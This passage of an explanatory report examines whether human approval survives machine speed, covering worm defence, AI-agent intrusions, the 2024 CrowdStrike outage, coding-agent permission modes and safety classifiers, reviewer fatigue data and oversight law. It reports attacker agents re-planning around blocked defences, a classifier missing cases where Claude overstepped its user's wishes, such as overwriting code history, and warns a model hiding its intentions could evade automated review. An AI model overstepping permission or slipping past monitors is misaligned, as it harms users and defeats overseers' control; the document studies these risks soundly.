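| Decide | Groups and ranks alerts, and dismisses familiar false ones | Working out how far an intruder got and what they want |
| Contain | Blocks known malware, isolates a laptop, suspends an account | Disconnecting a critical server or a whole network |
| Repair | Installs routine updates and drafts patches | Accepting new code and restarting critical services |
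| Strike back | Very little, as far as the public knows | Choosing whether to attack, and whom |

### Slammer and the case for automatic blocking

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its growth by recording the traffic that reached certain blocks of internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines in total, reaching more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks. Cash machines failed and airlines cancelled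 flights.

While a worm is still spreading freely,

growth during a delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

An administrator who took one minute to approve a block would have let Slammer multiply about 133-fold. Code Red, a worm from 2001 with a doubling time of 37 minutes, would have grown by about 2% in the same minute. Slammer spread faster because it fitted into a single packet of data and needed no answer from the computers it tried to infect, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each computer.

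Administrators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many had blocked traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel that the Slammer worm used. This eased the congestion but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly every one it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

Automated blocking suited Slammer for reasons besides speed. The worm was easy to recognise, and little important traffic used port 1434, so a block seldom stopped anything useful. Blocking port 80, which carries web traffic, might have done more damage than a worm that used it. An administrator could also lift a block later without losing anything stored on the computer.

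Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners of the infected machines had not installed it. That delay was part of the reason defenders needed fast blocking.

### Intruders who move in minutes

Most intrusions spread more slowly than Slammer because a person, or now an AI agent, has to explore the network. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to a second. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report as 1 hour 58 minutes. CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within 10 and fixing it within 60. A team that only just met those targets would now finish about half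 an hour after the average intruder had reached a second computer.

CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it gains when customers think people respond too slowly to attacks. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for a fee, has a similar interest. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). The first group also often installs the second group's tools while breaking in, so the 22 seconds reflects preparation more than quick decisions.

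In the same Mandiant data, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Removing an approval step would not shorten that time, because nobody can approve a response until there is an alert.

Attackers also exploit newly published flaws sooner. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with publicly available attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) gives a later figure of 91%, with the fastest attack after 35 minutes. Both percentages cover only flaws that attackers used, so they do not mean that nine in ten published flaws are attacked within two days. Comparisons with earlier years also need care because CrowdStrike's 2026 threat-hunting report includes automated attacks, which previous editions left out (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds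 AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026).

Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that attackers struck, on average, a week before a patch came out. Even instant patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the patch, so defenders then have to rely on containment.

AI agents shorten the pauses between an attacker's steps. Columbus describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which one AI agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. When the network's defences blocked their first attempt, they switched to another route within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later they had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls log-ins. The agents revised their plan without a human approving each step. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour,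 or one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, an agent could issue six more commands while an analyst took 15 seconds to approve a countermeasure.

Approval steps can also hold up attackers' agents. In a break-in that Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 investigated, the attacker used agents that "re-planned in real time" and tried to plant backdoors in the victim's cloud settings. Branch protection stopped those changes, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. Branch protection is a setting for shared code that can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect.

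### Schneier's argument for keeping people

In March 2017, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected to companies that promised to replace human responders with software. "You can only automate what you're certain about," he wrote in *Security Orchestration and Incident Response*. He thought automation worked for antivirus software, firewalls, patching and log-in systems, because these are right almost every time and organisations have ways to recover when they are wrong. An intrusion is different because the intruder adapts and defenders never have enough data to be sure what is happening. Schneier wanted software to assist the people who interpret the situation and choose the response. His own company, by then part of IBM, sold tools for incident response teams.

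He expected computers to take over this work eventually, perhaps within the lifetimes of his readers' children. By 2025 he was more worried. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, he and two co-authors warned that AI systems might soon find flaws and attack faster than any human defender could respond. This doesn't refute his earlier argument, because a faster attack makes waiting more harmful but doesn't make the evidence any clearer.

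His rule is too strict for another reason. Whether to automate a decision depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on certainty. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, while failing to isolate one that an intruder controls costs $100,000. Under the rule p > W / (W + L), used earlier for missile warnings, isolating the laptop at once is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 0.2%. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $300,000, and missing an intrusion still costs $100,000, the threshold is 75%. A company can therefore automate a very uncertain decision about a laptop and still want a person to judge a fairly clear alarm about the server.

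### Cutting off a machine or an account

Security products have moved in this direction since 2017. Microsoft's Defender software can isolate a computer from others on its network or suspend a user's account without human approval, and an analyst can undo either step afterwards. Isolation, like a trading firm's kill switch, stops the activity before anyone has diagnosed it, but the software can trigger isolation itself.

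Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes a customer who had set the company's software to wait for human confirmation. One of the customer's devices made a suspicious download and later downloaded malware. Darktrace argues that in autonomous mode the software would have responded to the first download by blocking all the device's outgoing connections for an hour, which would have prevented the attack. Darktrace sells this software and chose an example that favours it, but a temporary block does let the software act within seconds and then gives an analyst an hour to judge whether it was right.

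In September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that reports security flaws, by exploiting two previously unknown flaws in its ticketing software, Zammad. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an AI agent took full control of the system in seconds. Columbus quotes DIVD as saying that it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it.

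A rule that isolated the server as soon as DIVD detected the attack could have saved up to 28 hours, though not the first 19 minutes. The delay arose partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person and draw up a plan. A company with analysts on duty overnight should respond much faster, even if they must approve the response.

### Machines that find and patch flaws

Repair is harder to automate than isolation because a patch changes how a program works. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and wrote patches without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. An average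 patch took 45 minutes, and an average task cost about $152.

These results count against Schneier's view that computers lacked the necessary understanding, since the systems had to make sense of unfamiliar code. But the competition was easier than repairing a working company's network. The organisers could test whether a patch removed a flaw and left the program working. A bank also has to check whether the patch breaks other programs that depend on the old behaviour.

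Maintainers still have to accept patches for real flaws in their software. When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches, in October 2025, its researchers were also reviewing every patch before sending it to an open-source project.

The Cipher Brief's article treats reviews of AI-written patches as a growing liability. An AI system can write a patch quickly, but someone must then review it, and an attacker's AI system may need only minutes to exploit the flaw. Skipping the review would save less time than this suggests, because users still have to install the patch and often restart a service. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Justin Cappos, who thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. If he is right, reviewers still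 have errors to catch, even as the pressure to skip reviews grows.

Official deadlines add to that pressure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed one of the Zammad flaws on 2 October 2026 with a fix due by 5 October, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-102489* (2026). Three days is long enough to try a fix on a few machines first. But the deadline fell two weeks after the attack on DIVD, which shows how little patching can do against a new flaw.

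### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

In July 2024 CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage while updating its protective software, a task Schneier had considered safe to automate. Its Falcon software runs in the core of Windows, where it can monitor other programs but an error can crash the whole computer. The company sends Falcon small data files to help it detect new attacks.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

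CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but that program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces of information. Earlier files had caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never had to read it. The company relied on the checker and those earlier successes, and released the new file without first trying it on a small group of customers.

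Engineers withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff often had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

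Careful customers could not avoid this. They could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but that setting did not cover updates to the data files, which they had authorised in advance and could not delay. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and letting customers decide how early they receive them.

If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of those machines first and then waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the newest protection for that hour, which matters only if someone attacks them during it with the technique the file is meant to detect. For most updates, that risk is small. An hour's delay would be too long against a worm like Slammer, because nearly every vulnerable machine would be infected before the first stage ended.

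### Hurried patching in November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organisations were now repairing their systems too fast. A Microsoft fault disrupted email worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and the next day an internal network that carries classified messages at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the Trump administration said there was "zero" sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

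Of these four, only the NSA outage has been publicly linked to security patching. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had not come back up properly after patching. *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) cites several other sources for the same cause. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

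Microsoft's outage is a weaker example of hurried patching, because the defect was in a network fix that the company had begun to install in the summer. Microsoft also said that AI agents had not caused the outage. There is no public evidence that software patched the NSA's network without approval. But a person can approve a patch too hastily, and that risk grows if AI finds more flaws while the number of staff testing patches stays the same.

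### Responses that nobody can undo

A writer in The Cipher Brief argues that human oversight at machine speed can be a fiction, and wants rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. Security teams already make roughly this distinction. They let software isolate a laptop because an analyst can reconnect it, but they are more likely to want to approve an action before the software deletes data or shuts down a service that patients or customers depend on. A mistaken deletion may be permanent, and restarting a service does not make up for surgery that a hospital had to postpone.

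It is easy to misjudge which automated responses are safe, because the same action can be harmless on one machine and dangerous on another. Isolating a computer from the network for an hour delays an office worker by an hour, but it could injure a patient if the computer controls medical equipment. Suspending an administrator's account may lock out the person who could have corrected the mistake. Switching off a computer destroys the evidence in its memory, even if the machine restarts normally.

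An action that should be reversible can disable the means of reversing it. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a vital Windows file for a virus and quarantined it. An administrator can normally restore a quarantined file, but many computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection, so they could not receive the correction. A CrowdStrike update caused the same problem in 2024.

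Attackers can also trigger an automatic response on purpose. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out by entering five wrong ones. An administrator can unlock the account, but the attacker can lock it again each time.

Counter-attacks are harder to undo and easy to aim at the wrong target. Intruders often work through other people's computers, so an automatic counter-attack might disable a hospital server that the attacker had taken over. US law generally forbids companies to break into someone else's computer, even in retaliation. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired that the NSA was developing a system called MonsterMind that could counter-attack without human involvement. He feared that an attacker could disguise where an attack came from and provoke a strike on an innocent country. The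 NSA has not publicly confirmed his account.

A repair can become an attack when someone makes it on other people's computers. In August 2003, an unknown programmer released a worm called Welchia. It entered computers infected by another worm, Blaster, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic clogged networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. In 2021, the FBI removed intruders' back doors from hundreds of email servers in the United States without asking the owners first. Unlike Welchia's author, the FBI had a court's permission, and it deleted only back doors it had already identified.

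### Army Cyber Command keeps people in the loop

US Army Cyber Command both defends and attacks networks, so it has strong reasons to want speed. But in October 2026 its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of those tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

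Eubank also gave an example that suggests why the command has time for this. An agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If people then spent two weeks checking the result, the job would take 16 days, still about 11 times faster than before. A worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds leaves no time for such checks, but much of cyber defence is analysis that doesn't have to be finished in seconds.

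"Human in the loop" may mean something looser here than a person approving every action. Ceder reports that each team of AI agents checked in with its human team daily. At the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike attributes to attackers' agents, a single agent could issue 36,000 commands between daily check-ins, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Eubank was also describing current practice, and the board may let agents do some tasks alone once staff have watched them for long enough.

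## Human approval in AI systems that revise their own plans

Army Cyber Command's agents check in with people once a day, but a coding agent may ask its user for permission many times an hour. Coding agents work in a replanning loop, in which they write software, run it, read the errors and try another approach. Two leading coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies concluded in 2026 that frequent requests made users careless, and each built a second AI model to answer most of the requests in users' place.

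### Who answers when an agent asks

According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can choose how much to approve. In Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it can explore the code but normally can't change it until the user approves a written plan. Users can also write standing rules, for example to let the agent run a project's tests without asking. A bypass mode removes nearly all approval requests.

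In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and by late November it was the default for terminal sessions on almost every kind of account. One exception is organisations that have configured Claude Code for US health-privacy law, whose sessions still start in Manual mode.

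Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review, because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at length only about actions that look suspicious. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

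Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have gone to a person for approval, but a reviewing agent handled them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

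Both designs are forms of advance authorisation, but with looser limits than a warship's doctrine statement. An officer can read the statement and work out which contacts will trigger a launch. A classifier assesses whether an action fits what the user seems to want, and the user cannot predict the result.

### One repair, three plans

Suppose the engineer who approved the restart at 3:47 asks a coding agent the next day to fix the memory leak that caused the alert. The approvals in this invented example follow Claude Code's documented settings.

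| Plan | What the agent does | What she must answer in Manual mode | What she must answer if she approves a plan and then uses auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an old library | Edits two files, installs the new version and runs the tests, which fail | Four requests | One written plan |
| Rewrite the code that stores recent results | Edits four files, runs the tests and finds that old stored records now cause errors | Five requests | Nothing |
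| Delete the old records | Tries to delete them from the live database | One request | Perhaps a question, if the classifier blocks the deletion |

In Manual mode, a user may be asked to approve a tenth request that looks much like the previous nine but could cause the company to lose its data. In auto mode, the user may study a plan that the agent abandons after the first failed test. Approving a plan ends plan mode, so the agent can change course without a new approval unless the user turns plan mode back on.

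People rely on the plan they approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Relying on the approved plan is reasonable while the agent is following it, but the plan is a poor guide after the agent has revised it twice.

She could write a rule that makes the agent ask for her approval whenever it is about to touch the live database, even in auto mode when she has stopped watching. But she would have to think of the rule beforehand, and the plan she approved concerned a library, not the database.

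Developers also have reasons to discourage agents from stopping. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to its newest public model, lists unnecessary approval requests among the problems a developer may want to fix. It also suggests instructing the agent not to stop while it still has work to do. Removing needless requests leaves people more attention for important ones, provided the agent can tell them apart.

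### What a 97% approval rate can show

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Blockchain News reported the main percentages from the second.

| Finding about Claude Code | Date and sample | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans | August 2026; no sample size given | Does not show how many requests were harmful |
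| A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode | August 2026; no sample size given | Does not show how risky those sessions were |
| Full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by a user's 750th session | February 2026; people who joined after 19 September 2025 | People who disliked the tool may have left early |
| Users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns when new and 9% when experienced | February 2026; interactive use | Does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments |
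| Testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Published August 2026; 1,053 paid testers | They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects |

The 97% figure could mean that users approve requests without reading them, or that nearly all requests are harmless. The observed rate mixes the two:

rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the chance that a reviewer rejects a bad one, and f is the chance that she rejects a harmless one. If 3% of requests are bad, a careful reviewer who rejects 95% of them and almost no harmless ones will reject about 3% of all requests. A careless reviewer could also reject about 3% if 10% of requests were bad and she rejected only 14% of those and 1.8% of the harmless ones. In every 1,000 requests, the careful reviewer would approve one or two bad ones and the careless reviewer would approve 86.

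To tell these cases apart, a company needs to know b and c. It can estimate b by having experts grade a random sample of requests, and measure c by planting known errors. Anthropic's experiment planted one request showing a clearly dangerous command partway through each tester's session. The testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked only 943.

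This is strong evidence that approval can be nominal, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since its business customers finish about 25% more code changes in auto mode. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer guarding her company's database might check more carefully. But the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit explains that fall better than low stakes do, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

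In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one standing approval rule, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language in which an agent can write nearly anything. These users had approved a whole class of actions in advance, probably to stop the requests for approval rather than because they had judged the class to be safe.

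Automatic reviewers make mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, for instance by taking a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite its history. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

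Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. They reject 39% of plans, so they must be reading at least some of them. But a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, so this does not prove that people would catch a dangerous plan. Planting errors in plans, as Anthropic did with commands, would test whether they do.

The interruption figures suggest that experienced users rely on a veto instead of prior approval, letting the agent act without asking but stopping it more often. This works when a long task is going wrong slowly, but it does not help with a deletion that takes a second. Turns are also typically short, with a median of about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

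### Forty requests an hour, or two thousand

Twenty agents that each ask for approval every 30 minutes send their supervisor 40 requests an hour. With one-minute reviews, each request would take about three minutes, including the wait, as in the earlier queue example. The real figure would be slightly lower because agents make no new requests while they wait.

Judging a revised plan may take longer than a minute. If it takes three, she can answer only 20 requests an hour. Waiting agents send no new requests, so the backlog stops growing, but each agent ends up working for 30 minutes and then waiting about 30 for an answer. Half of the capacity the company pays for is then idle. Even when nothing has gone wrong and no deadline has passed, a manager can see exactly how much output the company would gain by dropping the approval step.

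Real projects already have higher ratios. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts at writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first, which Anthropic published in September, took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The researcher gave direction but did not approve each step. According to Anthropic's account, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

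In the second attempt, published in November, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. If each agent had asked a person for approval every half hour, they would have sent 2,000 requests an hour. If each request took a minute to review, this would occupy 34 people without a pause, or 50 if each were busy two thirds of the time. Instead, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

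This was a favourable case for leaving people out. The agents had no internet access, and a program could check every step of the finished proof, so an error would mostly have wasted time. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar case, in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. There too, people could test the result before relying on it.

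Companies can therefore move approval to the point where work starts to affect others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, after human review. If each review took 15 minutes, the work would occupy about eight people full-time, which a large company can afford. The reviewer sees one finished change rather than the dozens of commands that produced it. This works only if the agent cannot do serious harm before the review. Reviewing the engineer's finished repair would be too late if her agent had already deleted the live records.

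### How overseeing agents can wear down the overseer

Adding reviewers shortens the queue, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work itself makes people worse at reviewing. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each action is safe. The agent produces more material than she can read, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. She also faces the approval fatigue and loss of practice described earlier.

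Training could make it even harder for users to review plans carefully. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent may then produce more of these.

Some steps of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about losing skill over months mainly on older research on automation and on studies of other uses of AI. One of those studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, so the study is weak evidence about whether supervisors lose the ability to spot a bad command. Mitchell and colleagues propose the training loop as a possibility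 but have not measured it.

Experienced users appear to interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence that they are not withdrawing from oversight. But they may be letting agents attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and the figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

Mitchell and colleagues would rather support reviewers than replace them. They suggest that a reviewer write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that software group related actions so she can judge them together. Employers could rotate people between tasks, require breaks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding sheer output and have someone other than the person who benefits from a result approve it, though a person using Claude Code alone can't separate those roles.

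Most of these remedies take time, and users may prefer systems that interrupt them less, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The remedies also address different causes. A break helps a tired reviewer, but one who has never learned to repair the service herself needs training. Hawley found the same lack of training in Patriot crews.

Automatic review reduces fatigue but may worsen the loss of skill. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user answered three requests in 10,000 actions. Those three are likely to be hard cases, and the user has not followed the other 9,997 actions. A company that uses automatic review therefore has more reason to make its staff practise, even though they seem to be needed less.

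### Testing whether approval is real

Hsu and colleagues classify AI agents at banks partly by whether people really review their requests. Their working draft of September 2026 sets out five levels of autonomy. Hsu formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks. An agent at level T2 carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves every important action. In their example, the agent prepares a loan application and pauses before each change to the bank's records. An agent at T3 handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain.

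To claim T2, a bank would need evidence in its logs that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. An approval button in the software would not be enough. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. The bank could also test reviewers by planting harmless but clearly wrong proposals and intercepting any that they approve.

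Approval times, edits and rejections are easy to collect but easy to fake. A reviewer who knows that her employer measures delay can wait 20 seconds before clicking, much as options traders once pressed a single key to satisfy a rule that required manual input. Results from tests with planted errors are harder to fake because the reviewer has to find the errors.

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes patience, because a small number of errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches nine of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The planted errors must also resemble the mistakes the agent really makes. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a subtler set would probably have produced an even lower catch rate.

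By this standard, Claude Code's Manual mode would probably not have qualified as T2 with reviewers like Anthropic's testers. It would not necessarily be more dangerous than an agent with no human approval, but a company should not treat such reviewers as a reliable safeguard. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent working alone within tested limits may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person to step in.

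They also warn against judging risk by autonomy alone. An agent that works by itself but only reads documents may be safer than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click. Approval matters more for the transfer because the bank may be unable to get the money back.

### Which work has a deadline

| Use | Main pressure on approval | Time available for a person's answer |
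|---|---|---|
| Coding and office work | Many requests and idle agents | Usually minutes to hours |
| Loan applications | Many requests | Usually hours to days |
| Card-fraud checks | An immediate deadline | Milliseconds |
| Military planning | Rivalry, and many options to check | Days for a campaign plan, but perhaps minutes when a target is moving |
| Cyber defence | A deadline and many alerts | Seconds to hours |

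These times are approximate. In most coding and office work, a late answer costs money but is still useful. A company can hire another reviewer, group requests together or let the agent work on something else. Card-fraud checks are different because the shopper is waiting at the till. Hsu and colleagues give them as an example of T4, their highest level, where the software decides within fixed limits and a person learns of any failure afterwards.

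Military planning used to be slow enough for detailed review. The Pentagon's Thunderforge programme uses AI agents to help staff in the Pacific and Europe prepare plans and simulations. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays claims that agents build a simulation in hours instead of weeks, and that planning teams in an independent test finished their analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality. The figures come from material promoting an e-book by Scale AI, which sells such systems, and the digest does not name the organisation that ran the test.

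If the figure is right, a 50-hour analysis would take 32 hours. The commander could use the 18 hours saved to check the plan or to act sooner. The same material cites a US military concept under which the force that decides faster wins. That concept favours acting sooner, but the software does not require it.

Targeting leaves less room for human approval. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool that would revise options almost at once. Suppose it produces a new option in ten seconds and an analyst needs 20 minutes to confirm who is in the building. Human checking then takes more than 99% of the time, so anyone trying to speed up the process will first try to shorten the check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September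 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it.

Planning tools have a real deadline when the target may soon move, as a missile launcher on a truck may within 20 minutes. A building will usually still be there, so the deadline for it is self-imposed. A commander who uses the same fast procedure for both skips checks on the building that she had time to make.

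### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

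The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts, so a veto may be enough if the overseer has time to use it. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Many of the uses discussed here fall outside Article 14. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses includes some credit decisions but not fraud detection or ordinary coding agents. An agent that decides on personal loans would probably be covered, and its developer would have to show that overseers can do more than click a button. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a test with planted errors would be good evidence that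 they can catch them.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to most uses on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company should check whether the postponement is in force before relying on either set of dates.

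## Does speed pressure make the loss of approval inevitable?

Several writers on war and cybersecurity argue that people will lose the power to approve what fast machines do, whether or not anyone wants that. Applied to AI systems that plan, act and plan again, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will revise their plans faster than people can review them.
2. Organisations that wait for a person's approval will lose to rivals that do not.
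3. Institutions will therefore drop the approval step or keep it in name only.
4. Nothing else can give people the same control.

If the first three premises are true, real approval will disappear. The fourth makes this alarming, because if preset limits could control a machine equally well, people could give up approval without much harm.

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre warned that armed forces might cede effective control to machines because faster reactions are so valuable in battle. He feared a "flash war", a military version of the flash crash, because battlefields have no circuit breakers. He did not claim that this was inevitable, and he later told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the tempo of war to reach the limits of what people can do.

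Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, go further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They call AI that makes lethal decisions without human intervention "probably inevitable", because people would slow down a high-intensity war fought at machine speed. But they end their series by calling for arms control, so they evidently think rules can still affect how armed forces use such systems.

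The 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the more limited claim that speed has made the loss of human approval inevitable only in some narrow areas, most clearly in cyber defence. It argues that people should keep making the decisions in most defence work, such as planning and logistics. Where reviewers cannot keep up, it proposes either slowing the system or narrowing its task until they can, or else admitting that the machine is deciding and holding its builders and commanders responsible.

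### Who sets the pace

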